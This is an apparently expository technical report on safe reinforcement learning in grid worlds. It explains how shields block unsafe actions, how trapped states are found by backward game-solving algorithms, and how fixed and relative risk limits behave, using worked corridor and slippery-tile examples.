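# Trapped states in grid-world reinforcement learning: what happens when every available action is unsafe

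## Grid worlds, shields and the states where no action is safe

In reinforcement learning, a trapped state is one where no harm has happened yet but none of the agent's available actions counts as safe. Trapped states are a problem for shields, which protect a learning agent by blocking unsafe actions, because blocking only helps if a safe action remains. Grid worlds, small artificial environments made of cells, are useful for studying this problem because a researcher can list and check every state.

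Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, called episodes, it learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state or, for some policies, a probability to each action.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it as a finite set of states with one starting state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives, for each state $s$ and action $a$, the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that the next state is $s'$. The agent's objective is to maximise its expected return

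$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A state has to include everything that affects what can happen next, so it is usually more than the agent's position. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on a version of the arcade game PAC-MAN in which a state consists of the positions of the player and every ghost, and whose turn it is. The classic maze has roughly $10^{12}$ such states, even without including the dots the player collects.

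Most grid worlds are much smaller. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of them on grids of at most ten cells by ten. The agent occupies one cell and can go left, right, up or down; if a wall is in the way, it stays put. They defend such toy worlds as a minimal check, on the grounds that an algorithm which misbehaves here is unlikely to behave in a real and more complicated setting. (The converse doesn't follow, and they don't claim it.)

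The hazards are simple too. One of these worlds has a lake of lava with a bridge across it, and the bridge shifts by one cell between training and test. In another, a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of both worlds without describing the goal. GPT-5-mini averaged about 46 points on the island, roughly the maximum, but about −34 on the lava world, where the maximum is near 40. In one episode the model misjudged which column it was in and moved up while still underneath a lava cell.

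Stationary lava rarely traps an agent, though. If moves are reliable, an agent at the edge can always go back the way it came. A trap needs something that can prevent this retreat, such as pursuers or slippery tiles, where a step north may carry the agent east. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, added both to MiniGrid, a popular library of grid worlds.

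### Learning by trial and error, and how a shield interferes

An agent that doesn't know what its actions do has to try them to find out. Common exploration methods make it act randomly some of the time, and Leike and colleagues point out that random actions aren't guaranteed to be safe. Designers can add a penalty for falling into lava, but an agent without a model that lets it look ahead has to fall in before it can learn from the penalty.

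Harm can continue even after the agent has become good at its task. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's worlds, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for slipping into lava, with a 0.1 chance of slipping on a slippery tile. The unprotected agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. This matters little in a simulation, but it matters for a robot that has to learn on a real floor.

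A shield handles the problem outside the learning algorithm. Its designer supplies a model of the environment and marks as unsafe the states in which the harm has happened. A program works out in advance which actions are acceptable in each state. The designer can put the result in one of two places.

Suppose the agent stands on a cell with lava directly to the north and open floor on the other sides. A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of only east, south and west to pick from. A post-shield acts after the agent chooses. If the agent picks north, the post-shield sends a different move, say east, to the environment. It lets safe moves, such as west, through unchanged.

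Pre-shields and post-shields differ mostly in engineering. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm but can interfere with learning, because the agent may credit a reward to the action it chose instead of the one that was executed. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows how to convert each kind into the other. For instance, allowing only the choices that a post-shield would leave unchanged gives a pre-shield.

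Over 300 training episodes in a nine-by-seven PAC-MAN maze with one ghost, Jansen and colleagues' learning agent won 84% of its games with a shield and 4% without one.

A shield needs no foresight to keep an agent from stepping into lava. It is harder to block actions that look harmless but lead to states where failure is unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet.

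### A corridor with a pursuer outside

The rest of this report uses one small example. A corridor one cell wide runs from cell 1 to cell 8, with a wall behind cell 8. Cell 1 opens onto a junction (J). The junction has two other exits, a shelter (S) right next to it and an arm through which a pursuer arrives.

```
   pursuer's arm               corridor
...[ ][ ][ ][ ][J][1][2][3][4][5][6][7][8]|
               [S]
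```

In each turn the agent moves first and the pursuer second, and each moves one cell or stays put. They cannot pass each other, and the pursuer cannot enter the shelter. A state is unsafe when both are in the same cell. While the pursuer is still in its arm, we can describe the situation by the agent's depth in the corridor, $d$, and the pursuer's distance from the junction, $k$.

Suppose the agent has gone in to fetch something and is in cell 5. It needs five moves to reach the junction and a sixth to reach the shelter. If the pursuer starts six steps from the junction and heads straight there, after five turns the agent is on the junction and the pursuer is next to it. The agent moves first, so it gets into the shelter.

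If the pursuer starts one step closer, at $k = 5$, it and the agent both reach the junction on their fifth move. The agent could stop in cell 1, but the pursuer would then block the only exit. In general, the agent can be sure of getting out only if $k$ is greater than $d$.

The example is useful because it shows that a trapped agent can go many turns before it is caught. From $d = 5$, $k = 5$, the agent can retreat to cell 8. The pursuer then needs five moves to reach the junction and eight more to reach the back wall, so it captures the agent on turn 13. If the agent is in cell 8 and the pursuer is eight steps from the junction, the capture comes on turn 16, and the pursuer is outside the corridor for half of that time. An observer watching only for collisions would see nothing wrong until the capture.

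The mistake happens earlier still. Take $d = 4$, $k = 6$, where the agent can still get out. If it steps from cell 4 to cell 5 while the pursuer takes one step closer, the result is $d = 5$, $k = 5$. So a shield that is any use here has to forbid a step onto an empty, ordinary cell while the pursuer is ten cells away. If the agent instead stands still for that turn, it is at $d = 4$, $k = 5$, and now even standing still would lose; the only acceptable move is towards the exit. (The next section works such states out systematically, backwards from the capture.)

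### What "no safe action" can mean

The corridor argument assumed that the pursuer heads straight for the agent. Whether the agent at $d = 5$, $k = 5$ is trapped depends on that assumption and on what "trapped" means. The literature uses the word in at least three senses, which differ in strength, and people who confuse them disagree about whether anything can still be done.

**Harm is certain** when every course of action ends in an unsafe state. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state irrecoverable, as when a car has not yet hit the pedestrian ahead but is too fast and too close to stop. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses the same word, and calls a state "viable" if some policy stays safe from there forever. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) adds the number of steps within which harm must occur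 whatever the agent does. If the pursuer always heads for the agent, that number is 13 at $d = 5$, $k = 5$. The idea also applies when chance is involved. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), a dead-end is a patient's state from which the bad outcome follows even if every later treatment is the best available.

**Harm in the worst case.** Whatever the agent does, the environment could force it into an unsafe state, but might not. Some of the shielding literature uses this meaning, treating the environment as an opponent in a game. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, calls these states dangerous. The remaining states, from which the agent can stay safe however the environment behaves, form the winning region. The survey's example is a drone in a gridded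 city with a wind from the southwest. From one cell beside a building, the drone can fly north or east, and a gust could carry it into the wall either way. If gusts are rare, it will usually get through.

**Risk above a limit.** Here the designer picks a number, the risk limit, and an action counts as safe if its risk does not exceed it. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after it, assuming that every later choice is the safest one. Pranger and Könighofer write the pre-shield's list for a state $s$ as

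$$\{a : \mathrm{risk}(s,a) \le \delta\},$$

with $\delta$ as the limit, and the agent is trapped when this set is empty. So the same state may be a trap under one limit and perfectly acceptable under another.

The three criteria can give different results when the pursuer moves randomly. Suppose that when it reaches the junction, it turns into the corridor and catches the agent with probability 0.2, and otherwise leaves for good. The agent is again at $d = 5$, $k = 5$. Its best plan is to stay off the junction, which gives every first move a risk of 0.2. Harm is not certain, since the agent survives with probability 0.8. The agent is still outside the winning region, because in the worst case the pursuer turns in. It is trapped under a risk limit of 0.1 but not under a limit of 0.25.

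The meanings nest if they use the same model and look far enough ahead. If harm is certain, every action has a risk of 1, which exceeds any lower limit. If every action exceeds some risk limit, harm is possible whatever the agent does, and a worst-case environment can cause it. With the limit at zero, the risk-limit and worst-case meanings coincide, which is why Heck and colleagues describe classical shields as blocking any action with even a tiny chance of later harm. The worst-case meaning therefore marks the most states as traps and makes the weakest claim about each.

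The terminology is inconsistent. Könighofer and colleagues use "dangerous" in a worst-case sense in one half of their survey and in a probabilistic sense in the other. Pranger and Könighofer use it for states in which every action breaks the limit. Heck and colleagues define a safe action as one that keeps the probability of harm as low as it can be from the current state. By that definition, every state has a safe action, including one in which the agent is certain to die.

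In the stricter senses of "safe", a state may have no safe action, and according to the survey, "it is formally not possible to compute a shield if no safe action exists". A pre-shield would have to give the agent an empty list of actions, and a post-shield would have no safe action to substitute. The agent must still act, because standing still in the corridor is also an action and is no safer than the others.

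Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirements, if possible. How much this helps depends on the kind of trap. An agent over its risk limit can proceed if the limit is raised, but its chance of harm stays the same. An agent in a worst-case trap may well escape if its designers plan for the environment's likely behaviour instead of every possible behaviour. The car that can no longer stop cannot meet any requirement that forbids hitting the pedestrian, so it can only choose how the collision happens.

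## Finding trapped states by working backwards from the hazards

A designer can find the trapped states by hand in a corridor with eight cells and one pursuer, but on a larger grid they need a procedure that finds all of them. For traps in the worst-case sense, where no action is guaranteed to keep the agent safe whatever the environment does, the procedure starts from the unsafe states and works backwards.

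### The environment as an opponent

The worst-case meaning ignores how likely each result of an action is, so the designer first removes the probabilities from the Markov decision process. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 survey, describes this as a game in which the agent chooses an action and a second player, the environment, chooses among the action's possible results. Suppose a drone flies north, and the wind sometimes pushes it to the northeast instead. In the game, the drone picks "north" and the environment picks one of the two cells. The environment can pick the northeast cell even if the wind rarely pushes the drone there.

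This is a safety game, in which the agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe state and the environment wins otherwise. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can guarantee a win. Every other state is either unsafe or trapped.

According to the survey, one reason to use such a game is a lack of data for estimating the probabilities. The designer can also treat only part of the environment as an opponent. For example, the software by Pranger and Könighofer accepts models in which a pursuer is an adversary but the outcomes of moves on slippery tiles still have probabilities.

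Some safety rules concern the past as well as the present. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a robot that must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so its position alone doesn't show whether it has broken the rule. Each state in their game therefore pairs a record of how far along the robot is towards breaking the rule with a description of the environment.

Another of their examples, a water tank, shows what a trap looks like under such a rule. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry, and its inlet valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states: six stages of the valve rule times a hundred water levels, plus two special states. If the agent closes the valve at three litres, it may be trapped a second later with two litres left. Opening the valve would break the three-second rule, and leaving it closed could let the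 tank run dry.

### The backward algorithm

Here, a state is "lost" if it is unsafe or trapped. The algorithm starts with a set containing only the unsafe states. It then adds every state where, for each action the agent can take, the environment has at least one response that leads to a state already in the set. These additions may make other states meet the condition, so the algorithm repeats the check until it finds no new lost states.

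The survey runs the algorithm on its drone grid, where cells 5A and 5B are buildings. In cell 4A, described earlier, a gust can carry the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east, so the algorithm adds 4A in its first round. Cell 3A, one cell further west, doesn't touch a building, but flying north from there can end in 3B or 4B, and flying east can end in 4A or 4B. If 4B is lost, 3A is lost too, because the wind can take the drone to 4B either way.

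All this depends on which actions the model includes. If the drone could reliably hover, 4A would be in the winning region, since hovering there forever counts as a win. (A safety game doesn't ask the agent to get anything done.)

The round in which a state joins the lost set also measures how close the harm is. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) explains that after round $i$, the set contains the states from which the opponent can force a bad state within $i$ steps. The survey draws three such layers around its buildings.

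Rechecking every state in every round would be slow. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) gives a faster version, which keeps a counter for each state where the agent moves. Adapted to a grid world, it looks like this:

```
lost  <- all unsafe states
queue <- all unsafe states
for each other state s:
    left[s] <- number of actions the agent has in s

while queue is not empty:
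    take a state t out of queue
    for each state s and action a that can lead to t:
        if s is not in lost, and a is not yet crossed off in s:
            cross off a in s
            left[s] <- left[s] - 1
            if left[s] = 0:
                add s to lost and to the end of queue

winning region <- all states not in lost
```

A state with four actions starts with its counter at four. Whenever the algorithm finds that one of the actions could lead to a lost state, it crosses that action off and lowers the counter by one. When the counter reaches zero, the agent has no safe action left and the state is lost.

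The algorithm looks at each possible transition at most once, so its running time grows linearly with the size of the model. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the same bound, $O(m)$ for a game with $m$ transitions.

Linear time can still be too long if the model is huge, and each extra pursuer multiplies the number of states by the number of cells it can occupy. The survey reports that shielding methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. It recommends leaving out every feature irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination.

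There is also a compact definition of the winning region. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, define it as the largest set that satisfies a certain equation. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the equation is

$$W = \{\, s \notin U \;:\; \text{there is an action } a \text{ with } \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\},$$

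where $U$ is the set of unsafe states and $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ contains every state that can follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The word "largest" matters, because the empty set also satisfies the equation. A shield built on the empty set would treat every state as a trap.

### The corridor, round by round

In the corridor, one round of the algorithm corresponds to one turn, in which the agent moves and then the pursuer moves. In each state below, the agent is about to move.

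Round 1 finds a single trapped state, with the agent in cell 8 and the pursuer in cell 7. The agent can stay where it is or walk into the pursuer, and both end in capture. Round 2 adds the two states with the pursuer in cell 6 and the agent in cell 7 or 8. Each later round adds the states with the pursuer one cell further back. Round 8 adds the eight states with the pursuer on the junction and the agent in any of the eight cells.

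Round 9 covers states where the pursuer is still in its arm, one step from the junction ($k = 1$). An agent in cell 1 can step onto the junction, but the pursuer catches it there. If the agent stays in the corridor, the pursuer moves onto the junction and blocks the exit. The agent is therefore trapped at all eight depths.

At $k = 2$, an agent in cell 1 has just enough time to reach the shelter, so round 10 leaves out $d = 1$ and adds the seven states from $d = 2$ to $d = 8$.

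Suppose $2 \le k \le d$ and the pursuer approaches. The next state is $(d-1,\, k-1)$ if the agent steps towards the exit, $(d,\, k-1)$ if it stands still, and $(d+1,\, k-1)$ if it goes deeper. In all three states, the pursuer's distance is still no greater than the agent's depth, so the previous round has already added them. But if $k > d$, the agent can walk straight out to the shelter, as it did earlier from $d = 5$, $k = 6$. So on its own turn the agent is trapped exactly when $k \le d$.

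For distance $k$, that makes $9 - k$ trapped depths. Summing over $k$ from 1 to 8, $8 + 7 + \dots + 1 = 36$ of the 64 combinations are trapped. In the table, a number marks a trapped state and gives the round in which the algorithm finds it. A dot marks a state in the winning region.

| Agent's depth $d$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ | $k=6$ | $k=7$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
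| 1 | 9 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 | · | · | · | · | · |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | · | · | · | · |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | · | · | · |
| 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | · | · |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | · |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

The round number is also the turn on which the pursuer captures the agent, if the pursuer approaches as fast as possible and the agent avoids capture for as long as possible. This number depends only on $k$, because the agent can always retreat to cell 8, which the pursuer needs $k + 8$ moves to reach.

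### A shield that keeps the agent in the winning region

Once the winning region $W$ is known, the shield itself is simple. Alshiekh and colleagues define the list of actions that their pre-shield gives the agent as

$$\lambda(g,l) = \{\, a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\}.$$

Here $g$ is the current state of the game, $l$ is what the shield observes about the environment at this step, and $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the next state of the game if the agent takes action $a$. In the paper's version, the environment moves first in each turn, so a state belongs to $W$ only if the agent has a safe action for whatever the environment does next. In the corridor, where the agent moves first, the shield under the same rule allows an action only if every state that can follow is in the winning region.

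The actions the shield allows there depend only on the agent's lead, $k - d$, which has to stay at 1 or more. If the pursuer approaches, the lead stays the same when the agent moves towards the exit, falls by 1 when it stands still, and falls by 2 when it goes deeper. So with a lead of 3 or more, the shield allows every action. With a lead of 2, it forbids going deeper, and with a lead of 1, it allows only the move towards the exit.

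Suppose the agent is on the junction, the pursuer is eight steps away, and the agent's task is to fetch an object from cell 5. If the pursuer comes at once, the agent gets as far as cell 3. By then the pursuer is five steps from the junction, the lead is down to 2, and the shield no longer allows the next step inwards. If the pursuer stays where it is, the agent reaches cell 5 with a lead of 3 and can pick up the object. The shield only has to keep the way out open in case the pursuer comes, so it doesn't have to predict what the pursuer will do.

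Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield of this kind never runs out of actions. With the backward algorithm in hand, the argument is short:

1. Take any state in the winning region. If each of its actions could lead to a lost state, the algorithm would have added this state to the lost set. It didn't, so at least one action leads only to states in the winning region, and the shield's list contains it.
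2. Whichever action the agent picks from the list, the next state is in the winning region, because the list contains no other kind of action.
3. The next state therefore has a non-empty list too, and so does the one after it. Since the winning region contains no unsafe states, the agent never comes to harm.

Step 1 isn't specific to shields. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* states it for game graphs in general: outside the set that the opponent can force, the opponent has no move into the set, and the other player always has a move that stays out of it.

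The proof also doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. The agent can be untrained, act at random, or even try to lose, so the guarantee holds from the first training episode. But the proof does rest on three premises.

**The agent starts in the winning region.** Step 2 keeps the agent in the region only if it begins there. If a training program chose the starting positions of the agent and the pursuer at random from the 64 combinations in the table, 56% of episodes would begin in a trap.

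**The model must cover everything the environment can do.** It may also include moves that the environment never makes. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, an environment move that contradicts the model leads to a "paradise state", where the agent has won for good, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. Taken literally, this means that after a single such move, such as a pursuer covering two cells in one turn, the shield allows every action from then on.

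**The shield must observe the state correctly.** In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the designer writes a function that translates the agent's observations into a state of the model. If this function puts the pursuer one cell too far away, an agent at $d = 4$, $k = 4$ appears to have a lead of 1. The shield then lists the move towards the exit as safe, although the agent is already trapped.

### What the formula gives outside the winning region

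In the earlier example of $d = 5$, $k = 5$, the pursuer can respond to each of the agent's three moves by approaching, which leads to $(4,4)$, $(5,4)$ or $(6,4)$. All three are trapped states, so no action meets the condition and the pre-shield's list is empty.

The post-shield's formula leaves the agent's action $a$ unchanged if $\delta(g,l,a)$ is in $W$, and otherwise replaces it with some fixed action $a'$ for which $\delta(g,l,a')$ is in $W$. Here no such $a'$ exists, so the formula gives no result.

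The shield may have no entry for this state. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest simplifying a finished shield by deleting every state that is unreachable from the start. If the premises hold, the trapped states are unreachable, so deleting them loses nothing. But if a premise fails and the agent enters one, the shield has no instruction for it. According to the survey, designers therefore have to define a fallback separately.

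The formula also treats the agent's three moves as equally bad, although they aren't. Suppose the agent steps from cell 5 to cell 4 and the pursuer doesn't move for one turn. The state is then $d = 4$, $k = 5$, which puts the agent back in the winning region with a lead of 1. If the agent had stayed in cell 5, it would still be trapped. The shield's calculation misses this difference because it only records whether the pursuer *can* respond with a winning move.

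### How little the shield interferes

A shield could also keep the agent safe by never letting it into the corridor. To rule out such overcaution, Alshiekh and colleagues prove a second property, minimal interference, which means that their shield forbids an action only when necessary for safety.

If the shield forbids an action, then after that action the environment can force harm in a finite number of steps using only moves that the model allows. Now suppose another environment makes every allowed move with some positive probability. Whatever the agent does, this second environment has a positive probability of making the moves that cause the harm. It is consistent with the model and the observations so far, so a shield that must be safe in every environment that fits the model has to forbid the action.

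The property is relative to the model, so it is weaker than it may sound. If the real pursuer is asleep, the shield still turns the agent back at a lead of 2, which is not minimal from the agent's point of view. Similarly, the water tank shield forbids closing the valve at three litres because the tank could run dry, although the level might not drop at all.

A crude model can create traps that don't exist in the real system. Brorholt and colleagues study systems with continuous states, such as positions and speeds, and divide them into a finite grid of cells so that they can solve a safety game. One of their examples is a point that circles an obstacle forever without touching it. On a coarse rectangular grid, each cell covers many positions, and from some of them the point moves into a cell that overlaps the obstacle. The algorithm marks those cells as unsafe, then the cells that lead to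 them, and continues until no safe cell is left, even though the point never hits the obstacle.

Changing the coordinates solves the problem. If the cells divide up the point's angle and distance from the centre, a point that starts in a safe cell only moves to other safe cells. The algorithm then marks no cells as unsafe beyond those that overlap the obstacle.

The shield that forbids every possible route to harm is still a standard baseline. In 2026, Heck and colleagues compared it with shields that accept some risk. Their tests included a five-by-three grid with slippery cells and a pit, and two larger grids in which a drone makes deliveries past obstacles and other drones.

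### The grid-world experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on two grids, using a slightly extended post-shield. The agent ranks one or three preferred actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield picks a safe action itself. The ranking speeds up learning because the agent can update its estimates for every action the shield rejected and for the one it carried out. If the shield rejects all three actions in a ranking, the agent can make four updates in a single step.

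On the nine-by-nine grid, a robot had to visit several coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying too long on any of four bombs. Computing the shield took two seconds. On the fifteen-by-nine grid, the robot had to visit two regions while an opponent circled the centre, and computing the shield took 0.6 seconds. In both cases, the robot received a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking a safety rule.

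Only the unshielded agents had negative rewards. On the smaller grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also tried replacing the shield with a large penalty for unsafe actions. The agent trained with this penalty never reached the highest reward, while the shielded agent and an unshielded one with the ordinary penalty both did.

On the larger grid, only one version found the best path. It used a ranking of three and no penalty for actions that the shield had to correct. Shielded agents with a ranking of one, or with the penalty, were just as safe, because the guarantee doesn't depend on these settings, but they settled on a worse route.

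The 2018 conference version of the paper adds a maze modelled on PAC-MAN, 18 cells by 5, with one ghost. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield for this maze in under seven seconds, and the shielded player cleared the maze from the first episode onwards. This probably isn't a result of learning, because a player that can't collide with the ghost will presumably visit every cell eventually, however badly it plays.

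A similar test in the survey used two drones. One had to deliver a package, and in the shield's model, the other was actively trying to crash into it. Over five runs, the shielded drone never broke the safety rule and learned its route in a fraction of the time. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about the same reward, so the shield's main benefit was preventing crashes during learning.

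These experiments show that the computation is quick on small grids and that a shield can help an agent learn. They don't test the premises. Alshiekh and colleagues say that their models of the two grids were precise, and with a precise model and a suitable starting state, the proof already rules out violations.

### The same idea in other fields

Researchers in other fields have described much the same set of states, usually without a learning agent. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a textbook on planning, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, two metres from a wall. At low speed, the states from which a collision is inevitable are nearly the same as the collisions themselves, but this set grows dramatically as the vehicle gets faster. An agent that moves one cell at a time has no momentum, so speed alone can't trap it.

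In robotics, a trapped state is usually called an "inevitable collision state". *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines it as a state from which the robot eventually collides with an obstacle whatever path it takes, given how both the robot and the obstacles move. If the obstacles' movements are known, this is a trap in the sense that harm is certain. The paper also applies the idea to a robot with limited sensors in a partly unknown place, where it must never get into a position from which it couldn't avoid an unexpected obstacle. This second use is closer to the worst-case sense of a trap.

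Control theorists start instead with the states that are not trapped. The viability kernel of a system is the set of states from which it can stay within its limits forever. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* uses an approximation of the kernel to keep robots away from inevitable collision states. It describes the kernel and the set of inevitable collision states as similar concepts, although strictly one is the complement of the other. The basic definition of the kernel does not include an opponent. If the system must stay within its limits whatever an opponent does, the kernel becomes the winning region.

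In reinforcement learning, the idea is older than shields. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a chosen threshold. They call a state "supercritical", again in the worst-case sense, if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow.

Their test case was a simplified gas turbine. Burning more fuel produces more power, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming damages the machine. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the fuel level, so it grows whenever fuel is above 0.5, and the agent can change the fuel by only 0.05 at a time. By their formulas, a state with fuel at 0.95 and humming at 1 has a reward of about 3.6, almost the maximum. Yet even if the agent cuts the fuel by the full 0.05 at every step, the humming passes 10 on the fifth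 step and the reward falls to about −2, well below the threshold of −1. Cutting the fuel more slowly makes the humming grow faster.

Hans and colleagues call a state "critical" if it isn't supercritical but has at least one action that could cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state. In the corridor, these are the states with a lead of 1 or 2, where the shield has to forbid at least one action. Hans and colleagues count a state as safe only if it is neither critical nor supercritical, and they require exploration to start in a safe state. In the corridor, that means starting with a lead of at least 3, whereas the proof for the shield needs only a lead of 1.

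## When chance leaves every action above the risk limit

The backward algorithm doesn't account for how likely each outcome is, so it works poorly on grids with many random hazards. If every action on a slippery tile could kill the agent, the algorithm marks the tile as a trap, no matter how likely the agent is to survive.

In a small example, three slippery tiles lie in a row, with a wall (`#`) to the north and lava (`~`) to the south. W and E are firm ground.

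```
    #########
 [W][1][2][3][E]
    ~~~~~~~~~
```

On a slippery tile, the agent slides south into the lava with probability 0.1, whatever action it takes. Otherwise it moves west, moves east or stands still, as intended. All three tiles are traps in the worst-case sense, although an agent on tile 1 can reach firm ground on the next turn with probability 0.9.

Designers who use such odds set a risk limit, and they usually also limit the number of steps they count, because small chances accumulate. Suppose every step carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm that the agent can't avoid. The risk is 2% over 20 steps, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99% over 5,000. Jansen and colleagues point out that the long-run probability of a violation is often one, so any limit below one blocks every action. The survey suggests counting steps up to the end of the mission, the expected life of the battery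 or the time a safety procedure takes.

### Computing the risk of an action

Let $V_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already unsafe. If $s$ is not unsafe, $V_0(s) = 0$, and for larger $h$

$$\mathrm{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V_{h-1}(s'), \qquad V_h(s) = \min_a \mathrm{risk}_h(s,a).$$

Pranger and Könighofer use the formula on the left in their software. It defines the risk of an action as the average of the lowest risk available from each possible next state, weighted by the probability of that state. A program starts with $h = 0$ and works upwards, and according to the survey, the running time grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps.

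For an agent on tile 1, every action has a risk of 0.1 over one step, because the agent may slide before its action takes effect. Over two steps, moving west still has a risk of 0.1, because it takes the agent to firm ground, which is safe. Standing still or moving east leaves the agent on a slippery tile for a second turn, so the risk of either is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$.

Those two actions differ in risk once a third step is counted. From tile 2 the agent needs two more slippery turns to reach firm ground on either side, which gives $V_2 = 0.19$. Moving east from tile 1 therefore has a risk of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.19 = 0.271$. Counting more steps does not change these risks.

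| Steps counted | Move west | Stand still | Move east |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 or more | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.271 |

With a risk limit of 0.05, an agent on tile 1 is trapped. With a limit of 0.15, it may only go back west, and with a limit of 0.3, it may do anything, including walk all the way across.

The same calculation gives different risks for two actions that the worst-case analysis treated as equally bad. In the survey's equations for cell 4A of the drone grid, flying east has a risk of 1 because the drone hits a building with or without a gust. Flying north causes an immediate crash only if there is a gust, so with a gust probability of 0.05, its risk is 0.05 plus 0.95 times the lowest risk from the next cell.

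A shield with a fixed risk limit can run out of allowed actions even if the agent starts somewhere safe and the model is right. A worst-case shield does not have this weakness. The problem arises because an action's risk is an average over its possible outcomes, and the agent may end up in one where every action is above the limit.

Suppose one move on the firm ground has a 0.2 chance that a gust pushes the agent onto tile 1, and is otherwise harmless. The risk of that move is $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, so a limit of 0.05 allows it. If the gust comes, the agent lands on tile 1, where the lowest available risk is 0.1, so the same limit blocks every action. The agent is then trapped even though the model was correct, the starting state was safe and the shield worked as designed.

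### Fixed limits and relative limits

Suppose the agent has two actions, with risks of 0.30 and 0.12. A fixed limit of 0.05 blocks both, which seems unhelpful because the agent must act and the second action is much safer.

Jansen and colleagues designed their shield with such states in mind. It compares each action with the safest one available and allows action $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{risk}(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \mathrm{risk}(s,a').$$

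Here $\delta$ is a factor between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the shield stricter. In the fixed test, $\delta$ was the limit itself, so a higher value made the shield more lenient. With $\delta = 0.5$, the first action gives $0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.15$, which is more than 0.12, so the shield blocks it. The second gives 0.06, so the shield allows it. With $\delta = 1$ the shield would allow only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it would allow all of them.

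This test can never block every action, because the safest one always passes. If that action has risk $m$, it passes whenever $\delta m \le m$, which is always true because $\delta$ is at most 1. Jansen and colleagues also prove that, because the shield never removes the safest action, it doesn't change the lowest achievable risk from each state.

The cost shows up when the agent is in serious danger. The test allows risks of up to $m/\delta$, so the ceiling rises with the lowest risk available. For $\delta = 0.5$:

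| Lowest risk available | Highest risk allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 or more | 1 |

Once the lowest risk among the available actions reaches 0.5, the shield blocks nothing, even when a careful choice could still save the agent. If one action has an even chance of landing the agent in lava and another is certain to, the shield allows both. The relative test is strictest when the agent has a perfectly safe option, in which case it blocks even a one-in-a-million risk.

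Designers can soften this by changing $\delta$ as the agent acts. Jansen and colleagues store the risks in a table, so changing $\delta$ needs no new computation. They suggest allowing only the safest actions in particularly critical situations. They also suggest lowering $\delta$ to allow more actions when the agent stops making progress, then restoring it afterwards. Heck and colleagues also tested an additive version of the shield, which allows actions whose risk exceeds the lowest available risk by no more than a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.1 and a lowest risk of 0.5, this shield would still rule out any action with a risk above 0.6.

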